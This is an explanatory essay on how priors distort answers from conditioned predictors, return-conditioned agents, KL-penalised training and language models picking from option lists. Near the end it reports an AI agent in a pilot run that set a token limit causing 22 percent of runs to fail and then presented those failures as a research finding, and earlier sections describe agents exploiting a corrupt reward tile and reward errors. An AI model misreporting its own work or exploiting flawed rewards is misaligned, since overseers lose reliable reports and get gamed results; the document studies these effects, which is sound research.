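An oracle that learns from scores needs many outcomes before it gives good answers. An asker may hope to skip the scoring if they already have a predictor, which is a model trained to fill in the missing parts of records, such as a language model trained on thousands of business histories. The asker describes a company's situation, adds that things went well, and asks which plan the company followed. Researchers call this planning as inference because it turns a question about what to do into a question about what probably happened.

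A perfectly accurate predictor can still give a bad recommendation here, because the option most likely to have been taken, given success, is often not the one most likely to lead to success.

### The prior in the answer

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the company took option a, given success, is

P(a | success) = P(a) × P(success | a) / P(success)

Each option's probability is divided by the same P(success), so the most likely answer is the option with the largest product of prior and success rate. Suppose 60 percent of companies follow the usual plan, which succeeds 30 percent of the time, and 10 percent follow a better plan, which succeeds 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 companies, 180 succeed with the usual plan and 90 with the better one. A predictor given only the fact that a company succeeded should therefore favor the usual plan over the better one by two to one. The hospital's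 adviser named treatment A for the same reason.

The asker can undo the weighting by asking again without mentioning success, then dividing each option's first probability by its second. Suppose the remaining 30 percent of companies always fail. Given success, the predictor assigns 0.67 to the usual plan and 0.33 to the better one. When success isn't mentioned, it assigns them 0.6 and 0.1. Dividing gives 1.1 for the usual plan and 3.3 for the better one, which correctly favors the better plan by three to one. But the division magnifies errors about rare options. If an option's prior is 0.001 and the predictor puts it at 0.0005, the option looks twice as good as it is. Selection effects also remain, for example if companies try the better plan mainly when the market is strong.

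The asker can also draw an option at random, using the predictor's probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this never does worse than the people in the records. In the example, it raises the success rate from 27 percent to 50 percent. The guarantee does not cover taking the most likely answer. Suppose the other 40 percent of companies are split evenly among four plans that each succeed 90 percent of the time. The companies then succeed 54 percent of the time overall, and a random draw from the predictor's answer succeeds 70 percent of the time. But the most likely answer is still the usual plan, which succeeds only 30 percent of the time, so the asker would do better copying a company at random.

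Even the random draw sometimes helps very little. Russo shows that, for a single decision, the relative gain in the success rate equals the variance of the options' success rates divided by the square of their mean. In his example, people choose equally often between two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. Drawing from the answer given success raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, which is 1 percent of the possible improvement.

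### Wishful thinking

When outcomes have different values, the asker has to decide how good a result to condition on. Suppose one option always yields 90, while another has a 10 percent chance of yielding 100 and otherwise loses 50. The gamble yields −35 on average. But if the asker says that the result was 100 and asks what was done, the answer is always the gamble, because the safe option never yields 100.

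Participants in forum discussions of planning queries (short programs that infer an action from a desired result) call this fault wishful thinking. The program infers the action and the rest of the world together, so it can make a risky action fit the desired result by also inferring the luck that the action needs.

A softer condition has the same weakness. Instead of insisting on 100, the asker can give each possible case a weight of e^(U/β), where a smaller β puts more emphasis on high payoffs. An option's total weight is then

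P(a) × E[e^(U/β) | a]

With equal priors, the gamble outweighs the safe option once β falls below about 4.3. At a β of 1, the gamble gets about 2,200 times the safe option's weight. The exponential function curves upwards, so a payoff that varies gets more weight than a steady one with the same mean. The hospital's squared-error score had the opposite fault of favouring treatments with predictable results.

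Russo describes a way to condition on success without rewarding luck. The method rescales the payoffs to run from zero to one, then labels each case a success with a probability equal to its rescaled payoff. An option's success rate is then its average rescaled payoff. If the original scale runs from −50 to 100, the safe option has a success rate of 0.93 and the gamble 0.1, so with equal priors the safe option is over nine times as likely as the gamble, given success. A wider scale weakens this effect. If it runs from −1,000 to 100, the rates are 0.99 and 0.88, and the two options are almost equally likely.

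### Powers of the expected value

The random labels remove the advantage of risky options but leave the priors in place. One repair proposed in the forum discussions weights each option by a power of its expected value:

P(a) × E[U | a]ⁿ

Here U must not be negative. For the two business plans, U is one for success and zero for failure. Squaring the success rates gives 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054 for the usual plan and 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 for the better one, so the better plan now leads by three to two. With a power of ten, it leads by almost 10,000 to one. Closely matched options need much higher powers. If the success rates were 49.5 and 50.5 percent, with the same priors, the better plan would lead only with a power of 90 or more.

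To put this into a query, the asker supposes that somebody tries the same option n times and succeeds every time. The trials must be independent, or the answer will again reflect wishful thinking. Suppose plan X succeeds 60 percent of the time in any market, while plan Y always succeeds in a good market and never in a bad one, and the two markets are equally likely. X is the better plan, because its overall chance of success is 0.6 and Y's is 0.5. But if two trials take place in the same market, the chance that both succeed is 0.36 for X and 0.5 for Y.

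Long runs of successes are also rare, so a program that simulates cases and discards the failures would discard nearly every case. Repeating the simple query avoids this. The asker draws options from the first answer, records how they turn out, and conditions on success again. Each round multiplies an option's weight by its success rate, so two rounds multiply it by the square of that rate. Russo warns that this procedure is not forced to explore, so it can get stuck if it drops good options early.

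Another forum proposal is to draw the number of trials from a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, then multiply the payoffs from that many independent trials. The average of this product is proportional to e^(E[U | a]). The exponent is the expected payoff, so luck no longer gives an option an advantage, although the prior still multiplies the result.

### Agents that aim for a target return

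Researchers tested the reversed query on a large scale in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to collect rewards. The total reward over an episode is its return. In 2021, Chen and colleagues introduced the decision transformer, which learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes to predict the next action from the situation and the return that followed. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user sets a target return, the model predicts an action and carries it out, and the program subtracts the reward received from the target before asking for the next action.

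Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, showed that with unlimited data such an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

P(a) × P(target return | a)

Here P(a) is how often the recorded agent took the action. In one of their examples, a good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1 (taking their ε to be 0.1), but the recorded agent chose the good action only 10 percent of the time. Multiplying P(a) by the chance of success gives 0.09 for both actions, so an agent told to aim for 1 picks each half the time. Its average return is 0.5, when always choosing the good action would give 0.9. Changing the target does not help, because the only other return in the data is zero.

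They also proved that the agent acts optimally if each action has a fixed result, the target is the best achievable return and the data include episodes that reached it, however rare. Only the best actions can lead to that return, so the priors of the others make no difference. But such episodes may be extremely rare. In one of their examples, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, whereas methods that estimate the value of individual steps can combine good parts of different episodes.

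*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes failures caused by wishful thinking. Its simplest task has three actions, each taken a third of the time in 100,000 recorded steps. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time and a large loss the other half, for an average of −2.5. An agent told to aim for 1 takes the second action a third of the time, because a third of the episodes with a reward of 1 contain it, and takes the first the rest of the time. Its expected return is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5), or about −0.17.

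They also used a million recorded steps from a version of Connect Four in which the opponent has a 20 percent chance of never playing in the rightmost column, and five million from a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The table gives the best average returns for three methods, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-learning estimates the value of each action, with cautious estimates for actions that are rare in the data. ESPER, Paster and colleagues' proposed remedy, groups episodes by what the agent did and replaces each episode's return with its group's average.

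| Task | Aiming for a return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the agent that aims for a return is uncertain, because Paster and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that this agent could not average more than 0.2. The other results are clear. More data did not help either. The agent performed the same with 5 percent of the recorded steps as with all five million, as one would expect if the problem is the question and not the predictor's accuracy.

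ESPER, which sorts episodes into groups, can remove both distortions. If every group contains a single option, asking for the highest group average selects the best option regardless of its prior or its luck. In effect, the method estimates E[U | a] for each option and picks the largest. To form the groups, it trains one network to sort the episodes and a second to predict what happens next, and it penalises groupings that help the second network predict. Paster and colleagues concede that this kind of training can be unstable.

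Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, objected to aiming for an average return because two very different behaviours can have the same average, and the agent may mix them. Their method conditions on a summary of the future that contains information about the agent's actions but none about chance events. It draws many summaries, estimates the expected return of each and uses the one with the highest estimate. On 1,000 samples from a task like Brandfonbrener's, with the good action's prior set between 0.1 and 0.5, agents that aimed for a return of 1 were always indifferent between the two actions, while their method chose almost optimally.

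Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulated walk across a frozen lake, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. They used 100 recorded episodes with random moves mixed in. When 30 percent of the moves were random, the decision transformer did about as well as the new method. At 70 percent, it was hardly better than copying the recorded behaviour, while the new method still did reasonably well. The decision transformer depends on the quality of the records because its choices partly reflect how common each move was in them.

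### Where return-conditioning stands in 2026

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the trouble with random environments as a fundamental limitation of decision transformers that methods based on estimating values do not share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that choosing the target remains difficult, because a low target leads the agent to imitate mediocre episodes and a very high one pushes it beyond its training data.

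Russo has since worked out when a high target helps and when it hurts. In his simulation, 99 options average 0.5 but tend to land near zero or one, and a single option averages 0.9 with little variation. Counting an episode as a success only if it passes a moderately high threshold favours the good option much more than his random labels do. But an extreme threshold favours the volatile options. The good option exceeds 0.99 about 1.5 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for the most volatile options.

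*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) reports a similar result for a search method that repeatedly keeps the top-scoring share of its samples and draws new ones near them. When scores are noisy, this method finds options whose good results are very good, rather than options with the highest average score. The paper's modified version, Proportional CE, optimizes for the average instead.

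The reversed query is now common in training language models. Developers sample many answers from a model, keep the ones that a grader accepts, and train the model to imitate them. Russo points out that generating text involves no outside luck, because each new word is added to the ones before it. Wishful thinking is therefore much less of a problem when the grader checks a mathematical answer, but it can return if success means that a recommended investment made money. In both cases, the result still favors answers that the model was already likely to give.

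### Training with a penalty for leaving a base model

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving away from a base model, the version they started from. Let π₀(a) be the base model's probability of giving answer a, π(a) the trained model's probability and r(a) the expected reward. Training maximises

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of ln(π(a) / π₀(a)) over the trained model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for the answers, is

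π*(a) = π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for r(a) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for agents that take many steps. The training objective therefore has the same fault as the reversed query. Suppose the base model names treatment A with probability 0.6 and treatment B with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 5 and 9. After training, B is more likely than A only if e^(4/β) exceeds 6, so β must be below 4 / ln 6, or about 2.23. At a β of 4, A is still more than twice as likely as B, while at a β of 1, B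 is about nine times as likely as A.

For a single choice, however, the formula's exponent contains the expected reward, as in the Poisson proposal, so the formula does not reward luck. At a β of 1, it favours the safe option worth 90 over the gamble worth −35 by a factor of e¹²⁵, whereas weighting individual outcomes favoured the gamble. Russo describes the same difference in the literature on planning as inference. Exact conditioning changes the probabilities of both actions and chance events, while the practical algorithms keep the probabilities of chance events fixed and adjust only the policy.

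*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the value of β at which any two answers become equally likely. The paper tests this in a simulation where a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. The preference was predicted to switch to the rarer answer at a β of about 0.132, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. Developers often use values as low as 0.001, at which a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. At such values, the reward outweighs almost any prior, provided that training reaches the optimum.

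However small β is, the prior still determines which of several equally rewarded answers the model gives. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, mostly 1, which was already more likely under the base model. So if a coarse grader marks both a mediocre plan and an excellent one as "acceptable", the trained model will keep recommending whichever was more common.

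Their remedy replaces the reward of every answer above a threshold with r(z) + β × (ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(a)), where z is a common good answer. This cancels the prior but makes all good answers equally likely. An asker who wants the best one can instead subtract β × ln π₀(a) from each answer's own reward, which makes each answer's probability at the optimum proportional to e^(r(a)/β). At a β of 4, B is then about 2.7 times as likely as A.

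*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by the current model's probability of producing it. Without a penalty, the model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so here it gives A 5 times for every 9 times it gives B. This works better for getting a variety of good answers than for getting the best one.

Lowering β has drawbacks too. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained models on mathematics and found that a stronger penalty delayed training collapse but made the models considerably less accurate. Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily remove the prior. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), training with an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from its base.

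### Keeping the prior on purpose

Although the prior can distort the answer, it can also protect the asker if the measured rewards contain mistakes. People may avoid an option because it has a serious drawback that the measured reward leaves out, and an adviser that ignores how rarely they choose it loses that information.

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer to use this. It ranks the options by their estimated value, takes the top share q of the base distribution, and picks at random from that share according to the base probabilities. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and whose goal does not include avoiding a crash. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 would choose randomly from the most profitable tenth of ordinary trading strategies.

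A quantilizer limits hidden harm because it never makes any option more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the options' hidden harm averages c under the base distribution, it averages at most c/q under the quantilizer.

Suppose a third treatment, X, has a base probability of one in a million, a measured reward of 20 and a true value of −1,000. A system that maximises the measured reward always picks X. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 picks X once in 100,000 choices, which lowers the average true value by 0.01 points, and otherwise picks B. A system trained with a KL penalty and a β of 1 would pick X about 35 percent of the time, because e²⁰ is large enough to make up for the tiny prior. With a β of 2, it would pick X about 0.1 percent of the time, but this β is close to the value at which A overtakes B.

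The quantilizer selects B here only because B already makes up a tenth of the base distribution. If B had a prior of 0.001, the same quantilizer would select it about one time in 100. The limit that protects against rare mistakes also makes the quantilizer neglect rare good options, and an asker can't avoid this tradeoff without some further way to tell those mistakes from the good options.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) compared the approaches in a small grid world. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and a corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. After a million steps, an ordinary learning agent was spending almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent had a similar measured reward but a much higher true reward, though its results varied more. The best cut-off depended on the number of goal tiles, which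 a designer might not know in advance.

Other methods limit rare options to different degrees. Russo compares how much each can raise the probability of an option with prior δ while staying within a fixed distance of the recorded behaviour. The limit scales as 1 / ln(1/δ) if KL divergence measures the distance, and as the square root of δ under the measure implicit in imitating successes. For a prior of one in a million, the limits are about 0.07 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors. Imitating successes is therefore slow to adopt a rare option, whether it is good or disastrous.

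A KL penalty can fail completely if large errors in the reward are not rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The factor e^(r/β) then grows faster than the prior shrinks, whatever β is, so the highest-scoring answers may be mostly errors. Picking the highest-scoring of many sampled answers may have the same problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty there that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, since the grader is reliable only on typical ones.

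Whether to trust the prior in this way depends on where it came from. *when to use quantilization* argues that designers may leave some failures out of the reward, but should include the mistakes they often make. If they do, a quantilizer's guarantee is useful, because the base distribution rarely contains the failures that the reward misses. The argument is weaker for a language model's prior, which also reflects the wording and labels of the options.

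A learned prior has another weakness. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a base model that predicts what trusted people would do. In a situation unlike any in its data, the model gives some probability to actions those people would never take, because it cannot rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability with only a small increase in KL divergence. They prove that after any event that is simple to describe but has never happened before, a policy can nearly maximise reward while staying close to the base model. Their bound on the KL divergence doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data.

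Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a system based on the language model Mixtral and found that it exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose using a base model that asks people for help when it is uncertain what those people would do. This would avoid the problem in theory, but the ideal version requires too much computation to run, and they had no practical approximation to test.

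## A language model choosing from a list

People who consult a language model usually list their options and ask which is best, rather than asking what somebody did in a successful case. Nobody scores the answer, so missing scores cannot distort it. But the model answers in text, and some texts are more probable than others for reasons unrelated to the options' merits.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If x is the asker's prompt and y is one way of wording option a, this probability has two factors:

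P(y | x) = P(a | x) × P(y | a, x)

The first factor is the probability that the model names option a in any words. The second is the share of that probability that goes to the wording y. The asker wants to know the first factor, but the probability of a phrase depends on both. If the model answers with a letter instead, its preferences for certain letters and list positions replace its preferences for certain wordings.

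### Common and rare wordings

Suppose a patient has back pain and the options are "painkillers" and "a supervised course of strength exercises". The model gives a probability of 60 percent to answers that mean exercise and 30 percent to answers that mean painkillers. Nearly everyone who means painkillers uses that word, so it gets 80 percent of that option's probability, or 24 percent overall. There are dozens of ways to describe the exercises, so the phrase on the list gets only 5 percent of that option's probability, or 3 percent overall. The listed phrase for painkillers is therefore eight times as probable as the one for exercise, even though answers that mean exercise are twice as probable in total.

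Holtzman, West and colleagues named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). In one of their examples, OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 has to pick the most populous nation in North America. It correctly picks "USA" over "Canada", but it picks "Canada" if the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA".

Their correction divides each phrase's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, a short text that sets the topic but leaves out the question:

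score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | neutral)

Suppose after the words "The treatment is", the model refers to painkillers 30 percent of the time and exercise 10 percent of the time, with the same shares for each wording. The listed phrases then have neutral probabilities of 0.24 and 0.005. Dividing by these gives painkillers a score of 1 and exercise a score of 6, so exercise, the better option, scores higher.

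The division cancels the wording shares, but it also removes the effect of how often each treatment comes up without the question, and this can go too far. Suppose the model had instead given painkillers 60 percent and exercise 30 percent. The scores would be 2 and 3, so exercise would still win, although painkillers would be twice as probable. The same division suited the question about successful companies, but when the asker wants the best option, P(a | x) may already be the model's considered judgement. Dividing it by a prior then finds the option whose probability the question raised by the largest factor, which need not be the best one.

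Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 13 multiple-choice datasets with every size of GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2. The correction came first or tied for first on 62 to 87 percent of the test sets, depending on the model. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on five of them, in percent. The middle method averages the log-probability per token so that long answers are not penalized for their length.

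| Dataset | Raw probability | Average per token | Divided by neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On the last two datasets, the prior contained useful information. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases from science lessons. Many wrong answers in HellaSwag are odd sentences that another model wrote, and dividing by a sentence's own probability hides how odd it is.

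Holtzman and colleagues also reversed some questions. They measured how probable "the bar closed" is after "It was 3 AM so", rather than how probable "it was 3 AM" is after "The bar closed because". Every option is then scored on the probability of the same words. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original direction, but in the reversed direction the log-probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12. They conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason raw probability does badly, but their overall results support this only weakly. Reversing the questions made raw probability more accurate for four of the eight model sizes, and not for the largest.

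### Labels and worked examples

An asker can avoid the competition between wordings by labelling the options and asking for a label. But models are biased toward some labels too. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 sorted texts into the category "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the dataset had equal numbers of both. It tended to predict labels more often if they were common on the web.

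The worked examples in a prompt also shift the answer. GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often among the examples or near the end of them. Reordering four examples changed one small GPT-3 model's accuracy at judging film reviews from 54 to 93 percent.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, keeps the whole prompt but replaces the item in question with something empty, such as "N/A". If p(i) is the probability of label i for the real item and p₀(i) is its probability for the empty one, the corrected score is

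p(i) / p₀(i)

After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 percent probability of being positive. To correct for this bias, each option's probability is divided by its probability for "N/A". A review rated 58 percent positive then scores 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative. This method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

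This method assumes that an empty item should get equal probabilities for all labels, which is wrong if nine reviews in ten are positive. The empty item may also have associations of its own, so Zhao and colleagues average over "N/A", a masking symbol and an empty string. The value of p₀ applies only to the prompt it was measured with, so the asker must measure it again after changing the examples or their order.

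### Averaging over orderings

When options are labelled A to D, their letters and positions also affect which one the model prefers. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured these preferences in 20 models. On 1,000 exam questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy from 53.1 to 68.2 percent, putting it ahead of the stronger GPT-3.5 Turbo.

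To test whether the models favored certain letters or certain positions in the list, they measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with ordinary lists and 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that A could appear anywhere in the list. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. The letters were therefore the main cause of the variation for this model, but some other models still clearly favored certain positions. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to treat the shuffled options fairly did not help (6.1), and asking it to reason step by step helped only a little (4.5).

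The standard remedy is to ask again with the options in other orders and average each option's probability:

P_avg(a) = (1/K) × Σ P(label of a in ordering k | ordering k)

The sum runs over the K orderings. Using every ordering takes 24 responses for four options and over 3.6 million for ten. Rotating the list takes n responses for n options and pairs each option with each letter once.

Suppose a model favours Y over X by 0.6 to 0.4 on merit, but also favours the letter A over B by 0.7 to 0.3, and the two preferences multiply. If X is listed first, as A, it gets 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and Y gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Rescaled to add up to one, these are 0.61 and 0.39, so X wins. If Y is listed first, it wins by 0.78 to 0.22. Averaging the two orders gives Y 0.58 and X 0.42, so Y wins, though by slightly less than it should.

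Zheng and colleagues' own method, PriDe, uses the rotations to estimate the preference for each letter and then divides by it:

prior(A) ∝ geometric mean of P(A | ordering k) over the orderings

corrected(a) ∝ P(label of a) / prior(label of a)

The geometric mean works because each option appears equally often under each letter, so the options' merits multiply every letter's mean by the same factor. In the example, the means for A and B are 0.688 and 0.295, a ratio of exactly 0.7 to 0.3. Dividing the first ordering's probabilities by these letter priors and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the model's own judgement, 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y.

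An asker with many four-option questions can rotate the options in 5 percent of them, estimate the prior from those, and apply it to the rest. This takes an average of 1.15 responses per question instead of the four needed to rotate every question. The prior transferred fairly well between subjects, but accuracy fell slightly when the new questions were very different from the old ones. Someone with a single list of projects has no other questions to learn from, so they gain nothing over rotation.

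PriDe also requires a model's preference for a letter to be independent of the option it labels. If the model barely attends to the 90th item on a long list, the probability it gives that item reflects almost no judgement of the item, and dividing by a tiny prior mostly magnifies noise. Rotation leaves each option beside nearly the same neighbours, so an option that looks good only because it follows a terrible one keeps that advantage in almost every ordering. However, Zheng and colleagues got similar results from other sets of n orderings.

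None of these reorderings affects a model's preference for the text of a particular option. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the answer options of 400 legal questions without the questions themselves, placing the correct option in each of four positions in turn. The models' scores, averaged over the positions, were within 0.022 of their scores for the original order. The content of the correct option helped the models recognise it.

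### Reasoning models

Most of these methods date from a time when models answered immediately. A reasoning model first writes out a chain of thought, which may settle the choice before the model reaches the final letter. The letter's probability is then a poor measure of how close the decision was. To measure that, the asker has to run the whole process repeatedly and count the answers, much as Zheng and colleagues took 100 samples per question from GPT-3.5 Turbo because its probabilities were not available.

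In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues showed that language models are better at tasks such as reversing a list of words when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested whether reasoning removes this effect, by giving the same kind of task to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. When the model decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens on improbable answers.

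o1-preview did much better than older models on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming acronyms from the second letters of words. But a gap reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for example by asking for reverse alphabetical order in a list where every word began with "i". They suggest that probability may influence both the writing of a chain of thought and the choice between possible chains. These tasks have a single correct answer and no list of options, so they show only that reasoning did not free this early model from the influence of probable text.

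Later models show little sensitivity to order on exam questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer choices in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test and found no systematic position bias in any of eight models. The leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed between 0.5 and 6.2 percent of their answers. Small models changed 25 to 30 percent, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so their changes look more like random variation than a preference for certain positions.

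Exams are a favourable case, because the order and lettering of the options matter less when a model is sure of the answer. Zheng and colleagues found that correcting for letter preferences mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence. Real decisions are often between options of similar merit, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) resembles them more than an exam does. Its scenarios about escalation offer five policies in random order. Over 29,580 answers, Claude chose the first position 22.1 percent of the time and the second 18.8 percent, whereas a model unaffected by order would choose each 20 percent of the time. The effect is small but far too large to be chance, and averaging over all scenarios may hide a stronger effect in those where the options are closest.

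The order of the options tends to distort a model's choice more when the list is long. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options and found that most models, especially smaller ones, disproportionately chose options near the start of the list. The pattern persisted when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, so it came mainly from the order rather than the numbers. A funder who pastes in a long alphabetical list of projects may therefore give an advantage to those near the beginning of the alphabet.

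*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had models choose among candidate answers to questions about videos. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to avoid answer A on one benchmark, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for which candidates it had to choose from. After this correction, the leading models showed no statistically significant preference, while the mid-tier InternVL3 models still avoided A.

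### Typical answers

The order and labels of the options are irrelevant to their merits, so an asker can safely average the model's choices over different orders and labels. A preference for typical options is harder to remove, because a typical option may also be a good one.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this preference to the people who rate answers during training. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had received equal ratings for correctness. The raters tended to give the higher score for overall helpfulness to the answer that a base model, one trained only to predict text, found more probable. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward as

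r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln π₀(y)

where r_true is the answer's real merit and π₀ its probability under the base model. They estimate α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Equal correctness does not guarantee equal merit, however. Familiar phrasing may make an answer easier to follow, and then part of α is a reward for something useful.

If developers train on this reward with a penalty for leaving the base model, the best policy becomes

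π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β)

so the base probability enters once through the penalty and again through the ratings. In the earlier example of training with this penalty, treatment B ended up about nine times as likely as treatment A at a β of 1. With an α of 0.57, it is only about three times as likely.

A smaller β weakens the penalty but leaves the bias in the reward. As β approaches zero, training picks the answer with the highest r_true + α ln π₀. Because A is six times as common as B, A gets a bonus over B of 0.57 × ln 6, or about 1.02 points. B loses whenever its real advantage is smaller than that. The figure depends on the rating scale, but with any positive α, some better but rarer options will lose to common ones.

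Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt rather than the training. The user asks for several answers, say five, with a probability for each. They tested it on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1. In creative writing, it produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request. In a separate test on poems, they tracked one model's diversity score through its training. The base model scored 45.4 percent. After it was trained on human preferences, it scored 10.8 percent with a direct request and about 30 percent with verbalized sampling.

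Asking a model for several answers with probabilities helps someone who needs ideas for the list, but the probabilities are the wrong numbers for choosing from it. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the numbers closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. These numbers estimate the prior, so a company can't use them to decide which state is best for a factory.

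Asking for many answers may work as well as verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the answers to simple questions when asked for all of them, with a limit of 100, and 77.6 percent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Models also don't always prefer typical answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that their answers can be too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

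When several answers are equally good, a model may still give the same one nearly every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should have been equally likely, and over 94 percent of responses named the same option. On some prompts, the favoured option was over a million times as likely as an alternative. Anyone who wants a random choice among options should therefore use a random number generator instead of asking the model to pick.

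Language models may show the same preference when they do research work for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for employees, and in research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. One would expect this if common ideas have an advantage over better but rarer ones.

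But we would also expect this from a model that can't tell which ideas are good, or that stops working too early. An earlier round of the tests points to such problems. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models. Neither round varied how common an idea was while holding its quality fixed, so neither can show that the prior was the cause. A direct test would give a model pairs of research plans that experts rate as equally good, one conventional and one unusual, and count how often it picks each kind.

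### Asking for the best, for values or for pairs

Much of this depends on how the asker poses the question. Asking for the best option on a list takes the fewest responses (one, or n with rotation), but the options' labels and order can affect the choice.

Asking for a separate estimate of each option's value removes the labels, the order and the other options. It also moves the option's wording from the answer to the prompt, as Holtzman and colleagues did when they reversed their questions. The model then chooses its answer from the same set of numbers for every option, so an unusual phrase no longer loses probability to its synonyms. But a model that overrates familiar plans will still overrate them.

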